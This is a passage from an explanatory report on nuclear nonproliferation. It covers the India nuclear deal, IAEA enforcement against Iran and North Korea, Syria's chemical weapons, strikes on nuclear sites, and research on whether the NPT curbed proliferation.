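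### The exemption for India

By 2005 the Bush administration wanted India as a partner against a rising China, but the ban on nuclear trade with India was an obstacle. On 18 July that year, Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced that they would end the ban. Doing so took more than three years, because India had to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, Congress had to change American law twice, the IAEA's Board had to approve a new safeguards agreement, and all 45 members of the NSG at the time had to agree.

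India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors, counting those under construction, under permanent safeguards by 2014. It also agreed to accept an Additional Protocol, though a much more limited one than other countries have, and to follow the NSG's export rules. It would not transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries that lacked it, and it would continue its moratorium on testing. In return, it could import reactors and uranium, and stockpile fuel in case suppliers cut it off again. India kept eight reactors outside safeguards, along with its prototype fast breeder, a type of reactor that can make more plutonium than it uses, and it accepted no limit on making bombs.

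In the NSG, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out for stricter terms, including that trade would end automatically if India tested again. The United States pressed them hard. On 5 September 2008, India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly reaffirmed India's testing moratorium, and the next day the group adopted the exemption by consensus. The members agreed only to meet and consult if India tests.

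Many arms control specialists opposed the agreement. Their main predictions can now be compared with events:

| Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|
| India would build bombs faster | SIPRI's estimate rose from 60–70 warheads in 2009 to 190 in 2026 |
| Pakistan and its suppliers would want the same treatment | Pakistan asked for an exemption and did not get one; China agreed to sell it five more reactors anyway |
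| India would feel free to test again | It has not tested since 1998 |
| NPT members would feel cheated | Many complained, but none left over it |

It is hard to see an effect of the agreement on the size of India's arsenal. India added about seven warheads a year after it. Pakistan, which had no exemption, added about six a year over the same period, growing its arsenal from about 60 warheads to 170. Critics had argued that uranium imports would free Indian uranium for weapons, because India mined only about 300 tonnes a year and its power stations were running at about half of capacity for lack of fuel. But the reactors that made India's weapons plutonium needed only a few dozen tonnes a year, and India could have supplied them first even without imports. The imports mostly went into electricity, and within four years the power stations were running at nearly 80% of capacity.

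The critics could still turn out to be right because of the breeder reactor. The *Hiroshima Report 2026* (Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, 2026) notes that in October 2025 India was about to load the reactor's first fuel, and that the reactor could substantially increase the country's plutonium production. Outside physicists have estimated that it could make up to about 140 kg of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for 17 bombs at 8 kg each. India says the reactor is for generating electricity, but inspectors will not be able to verify this.

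The prediction about China was more accurate. China joined the NSG in 2004 and so accepted the ban on new sales to Pakistan. It says an older contract covers the reactors it sold Pakistan later, a claim few other members believe. China might have sold them without the Indian exemption, but the exemption made it much harder for the United States to object.

Supporters of the agreement were also too optimistic in expecting large orders for American companies. In 2010 India passed a law that could make suppliers pay for an accident, and no American company had built a reactor there by the end of 2025, when parliament replaced the law. Since the agreement, India has joined three of the four supplier groups, but China has blocked its application to the fourth, the NSG, since 2016 on the ground that India is not in the NPT.

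The nuclear trade agreement with India did little for nonproliferation, because the plants that India opened to inspectors were mostly ones it did not need for making bombs. The best argument for the agreement is that 34 years of refusing to trade had not persuaded India to give up its weapons either. But it weakened the bargain with other states. South Korea and Brazil had accepted inspection of all their nuclear material and given up the bomb in return for access to nuclear trade, and India gained that access while keeping its weapons.

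### How other holdouts came in

France and China joined the NPT in 1992 without having to give up anything, since both qualified as nuclear-weapon states. France had said in 1968 that it would behave like a member, and after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme it did not want to be seen as holding the treaty back. China was trying to recover its reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, and it faced US complaints about its nuclear and missile exports. When France announced in June 1991 that it would join, China was set to be the only permanent member of the Security Council outside the treaty. China announced its own decision to join two months later.

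Military governments in Argentina and Brazil had built enrichment plants in secret, and both countries regarded the NPT as unfair. After civilians returned to power, President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina showed his Brazilian counterpart, José Sarney, the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and Sarney invited Alfonsín to a Brazilian plant the next year. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, threw a shovelful of lime into a shaft that the Brazilian air force had dug for a nuclear test.

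In 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate, ABACC. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The two countries then signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that put all their nuclear material under international safeguards. By the time Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, they had already accepted nearly all of its practical duties on terms they had written themselves. Brazil is now negotiating the rules for its submarine fuel under the same four-party agreement, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace.

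Sagan attributes the change in both countries to domestic politics, because the new civilian leaders wanted foreign loans and technology and wanted to weaken the officers who ran the secret programmes. Outside pressure also helped, as when Germany, which had sold reactors to both, announced in 1990 that it would soon require comprehensive safeguards. But Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since the 1850s, and neither had built a bomb.

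For other states, a single event or a single supplier often made the difference:

| State | Joined | Pressure or inducement |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | NPT, 1975 | Canada and the United States made reactor sales depend on it |
| Saudi Arabia | NPT, 1988 | American alarm at its secret purchase of Chinese missiles |
| Algeria | NPT, 1995 | The exposure in 1991 of a reactor that China was helping it build |
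| Syria | CWC, 2013 | The threat of American air strikes, and Russian pressure |
| Myanmar | CWC, 2015 | Political reforms and the easing of Western sanctions |

South Africa gave up finished bombs before it joined the NPT, but it had already decided that it no longer needed them. India and Pakistan have taken one small step similar to those Argentina and Brazil began with. Every 1 January since 1992, including years when they were close to war, they have exchanged lists of their nuclear plants under an agreement not to attack those plants. Neither lets the other's inspectors in, and even if they did, India would still have to take China into account.

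## What happens when a member breaks the rules or leaves

An NPT member that wants a bomb can cheat while staying in the treaty, or give notice and leave. Iraq cheated until inspectors uncovered its programme in 1991, and North Korea cheated and then left. Neither cheating nor leaving brings an automatic penalty, so governments have to vote at each stage on whether to take the matter further.

### From the inspector's report to sanctions

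Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board agrees, it must call on the state to remedy the non-compliance and report it to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* calls this process "clear, straightforward, and automatic" in theory, but in practice governments can delay or stop it at almost every step.

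| Step | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Inspectors and the Director General | The state hides a site, or keeps inspectors out |
| Finding of non-compliance | The Board, by simple majority | Members avoid the word, or wait for diplomacy |
| Report to the Security Council | The Board | The Statute sets no deadline |
| Binding demands and sanctions | The Security Council, with nine of 15 votes and no veto | A permanent member protects the state |
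| Enforcement | Individual governments | Some ignore the sanctions; others use force without the Council's approval |

The Board has found six states in non-compliance: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The Statute doesn't define the term, so the Board has some freedom in applying it. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding. It did make a finding against Romania, whose new government had itself reported what the Ceaușescu regime did, but it referred the case to the Security Council for information only.

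The Board also rules only on whether a state has complied with its safeguards agreement. No body is assigned to decide whether a state has broken the NPT's ban on making a bomb.

### Iran and the 2015 agreement

In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. The rules Iran then followed did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so the undeclared construction was not itself a breach. But inspectors soon learned that Iran had hidden uranium imports and enrichment experiments for about 18 years.

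Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate before involving the Security Council. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, and from December it applied the Additional Protocol. The Board held off on finding Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, after Iran had resumed part of its uranium work. It reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, three and a half years after Natanz was exposed, and Iran stopped applying the protocol that month.

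The Security Council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium and imposed four rounds of sanctions between 2006 and 2010. Russia and China voted for all four, though they weakened the texts. American and European restrictions on oil and banking in 2012 hurt more, and roughly halved Iran's oil exports. Over the same years Iran went from a few hundred centrifuges to about 19,000. Sanctions did not stop the programme, but they probably helped persuade Iran to negotiate, along with an American concession that it could keep some enrichment.

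The resulting agreement, reached in July 2015 with the five permanent members of the Security Council and Germany, capped enrichment at 3.67% and the stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg, and limited Natanz to about 5,000 working centrifuges. American officials estimated that Iran would need a year to make enough material for a bomb, up from two or three months. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol again, and the Council ended its sanctions.

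The negotiators also found a way around the veto, known as snapback. Any party to the agreement could complain to the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore the sanctions but not to block them. The Council's resolution, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), was to end in October 2025, ten years after the agreement took effect, and snapback was to end with it.

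President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that the limits would expire and that the agreement did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. American sanctions returned and most large European companies left Iran, so Iran lost most of its reason to comply. It waited a year, then exceeded the limits one after another. It stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, according to the IAEA (2025), and began enriching uranium to 60% that April.

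### The finding of June 2025

In a separate dispute over older work, inspectors had been asking since 2019 about particles of processed uranium at places Iran had never declared. The Board passed five resolutions between 2020 and 2024 telling Iran to cooperate. On 12 June 2025 the Board voted 19 to three, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in non-compliance (UN Geneva, 2025).

That resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), names Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad as undeclared sites. The agency had concluded that they were part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Iran kept nuclear material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, then moved it, and inspectors do not know where it went. The Board expressed concern about the uranium enriched to 60%, but it based the finding on Iran's failure to explain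 the undeclared material. It postponed reporting the matter to the Security Council.

Published accounts disagree about when the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) says that the Board did so in June 2026, because Iran had kept inspectors out of the sites bombed the year before. The Board passed a resolution on 10 June 2026, by 21 votes to three with ten abstentions, but the text, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), only recalls the finding of 2025 and regrets that Iran has not remedied the breach. The date matters because Iran blames its breaches on the attacks, and the Board made its finding the day before the attacks began.

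### War, snapback and the vote of September 2026

Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the plants at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. In late August Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback, about seven weeks before the clause was to expire. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft that would have kept the sanctions lifted. The draft failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions (United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*), and the sanctions returned at the end of the 30 days. Russia and China had voted for the draft. Under snapback they could not veto the return of the sanctions, but they could not be made to enforce them. They do not recognise the sanctions, and say the Europeans had no right to use the clause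 after failing to keep their own side of the agreement.

Iran and the IAEA had agreed in Cairo that September on steps towards new inspections. Iran took none of them, and formally ended the agreement after the IAEA's Board passed another critical resolution in November, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. AFP (2026) reported that the war's targets have also included nuclear facilities. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war and gave themselves 60 days to reach a final agreement, but the 60 days passed without one. In the week of the Board's September meeting, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan (Associated Press (2026)).

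On 9 September 2026, the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, by 23 votes to three (Russia, China and Niger), with eight abstentions. It was the first such report on Iran in 20 years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The four governments that proposed the resolution acknowledged that the IAEA Statute makes the report mandatory, and listed five meetings since June 2025 at which the Board had put off the report to give Iran time (UK government, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran*, 2026).

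The IAEA board's report on Iran to the Security Council had little practical effect. It added no sanctions (bne IntelliNews, *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council*, 2026), and earlier sanctions were already back in force. Russia and China would veto new measures.

### What Iran, the West, and Russia and China want

Iran denies that it has been in non-compliance and says that inspectors cannot safely enter sites under threat of attack. In November it told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not continue while President Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its programme, and said that the IAEA must keep its findings confidential. Its envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, argued that blaming Iran would reverse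 cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). President Masoud Pezeshkian has offered to accept verification as part of a wider settlement.

The United States, Britain, France and Germany answer that no state can suspend its safeguards agreement and that the IAEA sees no technical obstacle to visits. Russia and China joined Iran in a statement saying the report "lacks a legal basis" and politicizes a technical matter.

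Iran's fear of another attack is reasonable, since the United States and Israel have attacked twice. That fear explains Iran's refusal to let inspectors in better than its refusal to say where the uranium is. Iran could send the IAEA an account of its stock without letting inspectors in, though it may fear that the account would leak and be used to choose targets. Fear of attack also cannot explain the unanswered questions that led to the 2025 finding. On that point, the case made by the Western governments and in the IAEA's documents is stronger. But the United States, one of the four governments now defending inspection, weakened the Western position by leaving the 2015 agreement while Iran was complying with it and later bombing plants that were under safeguards.

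Nobody outside Iran can verify what has happened to its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA believes more than 200 kg remained at one site. By the agency's measure, one bomb takes 25 kg of uranium-235, which is the amount in about 42 kg of this uranium, so the whole stock is enough for ten bombs. Iran has already done about 99% of the separative work needed to make the uranium weapons-grade. By a rough calculation, a hidden cascade of about 170 of its better centrifuges could finish enriching enough for one bomb in about a month.

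Inspectors should check such material monthly, but when the four governments protested to the Board on 19 November 2026, inspectors had not verified it for a year and a half (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran has admitted inspectors only to the undamaged Bushehr power plant. In June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on the day the bombing began, and they still do not know exactly where it is.

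### Article X and North Korea's exit

A state can leave the NPT on three months' notice if it names the extraordinary events behind its decision, and no other party or court can reject its explanation. The notice period gives the Security Council time to act, and the Council can bind a state whether or not it belongs to the NPT. But a comprehensive safeguards agreement normally lasts only as long as NPT membership, so when a state leaves, inspectors lose their right to visit plants it built and ran lawfully as a member.

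North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement didn't enter into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors could test this because one isotope in plutonium slowly decays into another element, americium. Separating the plutonium removes the americium, which then builds up again, so the proportion of americium shows when the plutonium was last separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium on at least three occasions.

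In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites where it suspected North Korea of storing undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and on 12 March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT, citing American and South Korean military exercises and what it called the agency's lack of impartiality. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and immediately reported it to the Security Council. The Council asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. On 11 June, a day before the notice ran out, North Korea suspended its withdrawal after talks with the United States.

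A 1994 agreement froze North Korea's plutonium plants in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. It held until late 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret enrichment programme and stopped the oil, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would be out of the treaty the next day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

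Many governments rejected this. Article X has no provision for pausing a notice and restarting it ten years later, and North Korea had to notify every party, not only the Security Council. These objections mostly affect the date of withdrawal, because North Korea never took its announcement back. Even if the three-month notice period had to start again in January 2003, it ended that April. Article X does not make withdrawal conditional on compliance, so its text does not support the stronger-sounding objection that a state already in breach should not escape by leaving. Such a state does remain responsible for what it did as a member. The chairs of NPT meetings have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a party by keeping its nameplate in their own custody.

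The Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea only after it tested its first bomb in October 2006, and tightened them repeatedly until 2017. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The IAEA had acted quickly in 1993, faster than it ever has on Iran, but the Council did not use the time this gave it.

### Iran's debate about leaving

In late November 2026, Iran was still keeping open the option of leaving the NPT. On 19 September Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran had not decided and that its choice depended on American behaviour. He added that Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons still applied, but that "we do not know what will happen in the future" (Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026)). By 1 November he was saying that Iran could leave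 if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

Iran's foreign ministry declared on 9 November that the country remained committed to the treaty. Three days later the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, called for a review of Iran's membership and for "necessary deterrent capability", according to Xinhua. As of 23 November, the leadership had not yet decided on parliament's withdrawal bills (RIA Novosti).

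Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group described Iran as keeping one foot in the treaty and the other near the exit (*Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*, Al Jazeera, republished by the Dominican Republic Post, 2026). Staying while threatening to leave probably suits Iran better than leaving. As a member, it can present itself as the victim of attacks on safeguarded plants, and Russia can lawfully keep supplying Bushehr with fuel. Iran gives up little by staying, since inspectors already see almost nothing besides Bushehr. A formal notice would give the United States and Israel three months' warning and an argument for striking again, and once Iran left, it could no longer use the threat of leaving.

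### Proposals to make leaving costlier

After North Korea's exit, governments and specialists looked for ways to discourage others. Most of the ideas leave Article X as it is, because amending the treaty is close to impossible:

- Exporters could require a buyer to return nuclear equipment and material if it leaves. The Security Council encouraged this in Resolution 1887 in 2009, and promised to take up any notice of withdrawal without delay.
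- States could accept safeguards on particular plants that continue whether or not the state stays in the NPT.
- The parties could hold an emergency meeting as soon as one of them gives notice.
- The Security Council could decide in advance what follows a breach or an exit.

*Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* discusses "generic resolutions" by the Security Council, which would not affect states in good standing. Such a resolution might require any state found in non-compliance to give inspectors wider access for a time, and to keep safeguards on its existing plants if it left the treaty. Permanent members would have less reason to protect a friend because they would agree on the rule before knowing which state it would affect. Snapback worked on a similar principle. But Russia and China are unlikely to give up a veto over future cases after seeing how snapback ended, and the United States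 might hesitate too.

Iran and a number of other developing countries object that leaving is a sovereign right, and that penalties would change Article X without an amendment. This legal objection is weak where a buyer has freely signed a contract with a return clause. The larger problem is practical, because a return clause would have little effect on countries that build their own equipment. North Korea built its own plutonium reactor, and Iran makes its own centrifuges. The clause would matter to a country like the United Arab Emirates, whose reactors came from South Korea. Safeguards that continue after withdrawal would cover home-built plants too, but a state that has just expelled inspectors may not honour them, so their main use would be to make the breach undeniable.

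### Syria and its chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can punish a state without going through the Security Council. Syria became a test of that power. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, but Russia arranged for Syria to join the treaty and surrender its chemical weapons instead. The Security Council warned that it would impose measures if Syria broke the deal.

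Syria gave up the stock it had declared, but its forces kept using chlorine, and in April 2017 they dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia and China had vetoed sanctions about five weeks earlier. That November Russia also ended the work of a joint UN and OPCW team that had blamed Syria's government for several attacks. OPCW members responded in June 2018 by voting to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Its new investigators concluded in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights by 87 votes to 15.

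No country could veto that decision, but it came more than seven years after Syria joined and did President Assad very little harm. He kept his weapons and his Russian ally, and he stayed in power for another three and a half years. American missiles hit a Syrian air base in 2017, and the United States, Britain and France struck three sites in 2018. Reports of chemical attacks became rare afterwards. But by then the government had retaken much of the territory it had been attacking, so the strikes may not be the reason.

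Assad's fall in December 2024 did more than any of these penalties. The new government invited the OPCW in and, from March 2025, helped its inspectors visit sites, including some that Assad had never declared. But Israel had bombed suspected chemical weapons sites within days of his fall, and the OPCW's Director-General warned that air strikes could destroy evidence. Syria regained its vote in July 2026 as a reward for its cooperation, while inspectors were still searching for the rest of the programme.

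### What bombing achieves

The UN Charter allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Governments that bombed nuclear sites had no such approval and claimed to be defending themselves against a future nuclear weapon, a claim most international lawyers reject. How well the attacks worked varied from case to case.

| Attack | What it destroyed | What followed | Effect on inspection |
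|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Iraq, June 1981 | An unfinished French-built reactor | A larger, secret enrichment programme | Routine visits continued and missed the new work |
| Israel on Syria, September 2007 | An undeclared, nearly complete reactor | Syria did not rebuild it | One visit to the site, after Syria had cleared it |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, June 2025 | Three enrichment plants, destroyed or badly damaged | A second war from February 2026 | None at the bombed sites since |

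The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on Iraq's reactor. Israel's defenders argue that without it, Saddam Hussein might have had plutonium when he invaded Kuwait in 1990, though diverting plutonium unnoticed would have been hard because French technicians were to work at the reactor and inspectors were to visit. The Norwegian historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded that the attack turned a hesitant effort into a determined weapons programme. That programme relied on enrichment, which did not need a foreign reactor. The attack therefore delayed Iraq's work on plutonium but probably sped up its work on enrichment. The war of 1991 and the intrusive inspections that followed ended the programme.

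Syria is the strongest example in favour of bombing. The reactor was the hard step in its programme, North Korea had helped to build it, and Syria had no easy way to replace it. But Israel and the United States had not told the IAEA about the site before the bombing. Syria levelled the ruins and put up a new building. Inspectors found uranium particles on their single visit in 2008, but the IAEA's Board did not find Syria in non-compliance until June 2011. Russia and China then kept the Security Council from acting.

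Iran resembles Iraq more than Syria. It has thousands of people who know how to build and run centrifuges, and its most dangerous material can be moved by truck. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the June 2025 strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, while the Pentagon soon afterwards estimated up to two years. Both figures depend on how much uranium and equipment survived, which only inspections could establish. Before the attacks, inspectors regularly checked the uranium enriched to 60% and would probably have noticed within weeks if a large part had gone missing. Iran now has far less capacity to enrich, but if it began making a bomb from what is left, the IAEA might not find out in time.

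## Did the treaties stop weapons from spreading?

At a press conference in March 1963, President Kennedy said that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and that a president in the 1970s might face 15, 20 or 25 of them (Kennedy, 1963). There are nine today, and defenders of the NPT often credit the treaty with keeping the number that low.

This comparison is weak evidence. Kennedy was arguing for the test ban, and his figures described what might happen "unless we are successful" in getting one. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban that summer, five years before the NPT opened for signature. Nobody knows how many countries would have built the bomb without the NPT.

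Six countries made their first bomb after Kennedy spoke: China, Israel, India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. Only North Korea had joined the NPT before making its bomb, and it announced its withdrawal before it tested one. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. But North Korea secretly separated plutonium while it was a member.

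### Why members and non-members are hard to compare

NPT members have built far fewer bombs than non-members, but the two groups differed before anyone joined. Suppose 20 of 100 countries want a bomb. The 80 that don't want one all join the treaty, because they give up little by doing so. Of the 20 that do, ten join under pressure from allies and ten stay out. If the treaty has no effect, and half of the countries that want a bomb build one whether or not they joined, then five of the 90 members (about 6%) and five of the ten outsiders (50%) end up with bombs. Members would look nine times less likely to build a bomb even though the treaty had no effect.

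Statisticians call this a selection effect. To remove it, researchers would need to know which members had wanted a bomb, and governments hide that. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes a further complication, in which one government may join sincerely and a later one may want the bomb but be unable to expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. The treaty restrains such a country, but in the data that country looks the same as one that never wanted a bomb.

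In 2016 the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies of the NPT. Six had found that members were less likely to seek or get the bomb, and seven had found mixed results or no clear link. Fuhrmann and Lupu then tried to account for selection by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in a given year and matching members with otherwise similar non-members. According to CSIS, members in the matched sample had a 1.14% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65% for non-members.

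This is the best statistical evidence that the treaty worked, but it has limits. Researchers can match countries only on things they can measure, which excludes a leader's private wish for a bomb. Fuhrmann and Lupu found that a hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, but a smaller one could still account for part of the gap. Historians also disagree about when some secret programmes began and ended, and there are so few programmes that changing one or two dates can change a result.

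Comparing members with non-members could also understate the NPT's effect. If the treaty stops a country's rival from building a bomb, the country has less need for one, whether or not it has joined. The comparison misses this benefit because both groups receive it. Treaties may also help by showing what governments want. Kaplow (2015) argues that several agreements together reveal more about a state's intentions than any one of them. For example, a country that accepts the Additional Protocol as well as the NPT gives its neighbours more reason to believe it doesn't want a bomb.

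### American sanctions and superpower pressure

The political scientist Nicholas Miller gives the United States much of the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that threatened to cut off aid to countries trading in enrichment or reprocessing technology. Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller* reports that nearly a dozen countries started nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

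Sanctions have a poor reputation because they rarely stop a programme that is already under way. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014), which uses global data from 1950 to 2000, explains this as a selection effect. Governments that depend on American trade and protection expect sanctions to hurt them, so they never start a programme. The governments that do start one are mostly isolated and have little to lose. Anyone who counts only the sanctions Washington imposed will therefore see mostly failures.

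The timing fits Miller's explanation, but it fits others too. By 1980 more than a hundred countries had joined the NPT, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group had published its first guidelines. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, emphasizes the suppliers. More countries can buy what a weapons programme needs when suppliers compete for customers than when they act as a cartel. The treaty, the sanctions and the suppliers' rules all arrived within about ten years, and there are too few cases to separate their effects statistically.

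Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the treaty and superpower pressure depended on each other. In their mathematical model, the United States and the Soviet Union had to cooperate, because if only one of them restrained its allies, the other would gain an advantage. Coercion takes so many resources that they could use it only if most countries complied voluntarily, and the treaty's bargain gave those countries a reason to comply. Coe and Vaynman checked the model against records of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules. They concluded that the regime had substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

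Historians have questioned parts of this account. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017), a collection of reviews, Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman pay too little attention to the wider Cold War, especially Soviet fears of a nuclear-armed West Germany. He also notes that both superpowers put strategy ahead of nonproliferation when the two conflicted. For example, the United States wanted Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. Defense Secretary Harold Brown said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

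### Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan

Countries may also have gone without the bomb because an ally protected them, because it cost too much, or because leaders and voters came to think it was wrong. Countries that considered a bomb and gave it up provide better evidence about these reasons than countries that never tried.

| | Sweden | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| American protection | No formal alliance | Alliance, with troops in the country | Defence treaty until the end of 1979 |
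| Ratified the NPT | 1970 | 1975 | 1970 |
| Gave up weapons work | Late 1960s | 1976, with some later interest | 1977, then again in 1988 |
| Main reason | Cost and domestic opposition | American threats | American demands |

Sweden studied nuclear weapons from 1945, and in the 1950s its military commanders openly asked for them. But a bomb would have taken money from aircraft and other conventional forces, the governing Social Democrats were divided, and public support fell. The government kept postponing a decision while research continued. Sweden had largely given up the idea of a bomb by the time it signed the NPT in 1968, so the treaty made that choice harder to reverse but did not cause it. An alliance cannot fully explain the choice either, although Swedish officers privately expected American help in a war.

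Doubts about American protection led South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from the country. His government ratified the NPT in April 1975 but kept trying to buy a reprocessing plant from France. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and financing for a power reactor. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976, and the threat of losing more American protection led it to end the programme.

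Taiwan began its nuclear weapons programme after China's first nuclear test in 1964 and continued it after ratifying the NPT. It had a research reactor similar to the one Canada had supplied to India. The United States forced Taiwan to stop reprocessing work in 1977, but Taiwan later tried again. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

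When Taiwan gave in the second time, its defence treaty with the United States had been over for eight years, so an American promise of protection cannot explain the decision. Taiwan still relied on the United States for weapons, trade and reactor fuel. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* concludes from the cases of Taiwan and Pakistan that a threat of sanctions can stop an existing programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. His article on nuclear dominoes argues that several countries considered a bomb in response to China's test, but only India went on to build an arsenal, largely because the United States worked to stop the others.

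The NPT did not keep South Korea or Taiwan from trying to get a bomb, but it put inspectors in their nuclear plants and gave American officials a legal commitment to cite. Cost and technical difficulty probably explain why many countries never tried, but they did not deter these two governments either.

### Does peaceful nuclear aid spread the bomb?

The NPT might also have made proliferation worse, because Article IV promises help with peaceful nuclear energy. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help under agreements with other countries were more likely to seek the bomb and eventually get it. This included help that seems harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor.

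Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow reported a similar result in 2014 for IAEA technical aid, specifically aid related to making or processing nuclear fuel. Matthew Kroenig found a higher risk after transfers of bomb designs or of enrichment or reprocessing technology.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked at power reactors instead of aid agreements. His data cover 1954 to 2000, with one observation for each country in each year:

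| Power reactors in the country | Observations | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

In the bottom two rows, the risk is more than twice as high for countries with a reactor operating or under construction, but the percentages are based on only about 15 new weapons programmes, four of them in such countries. One of the four was Iran, where work on the reactor had stopped during the war with Iraq. Without Iran, the statistical evidence for a link between reactors and weapons programmes largely disappears.

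Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, so they would find it easier to build a bomb anyway. After Miller allowed for this, a country with a reactor operating or under construction had 40% higher odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A strong industrial base raised the odds about sevenfold. Among countries that started a weapons programme, those with energy programmes were not much more successful. Four of nine got the bomb, compared with three of the eight without an energy programme.

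Miller argues that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder. Reactors attract inspectors and spies, and most countries that have them depend on foreign fuel that suppliers can cut off. In the 1970s several countries used energy programmes to justify buying enrichment or reprocessing technology, and the United States blocked many sales or got stricter safeguards. Israel, North Korea and Syria instead built reactors in secret, without an energy programme to explain them.

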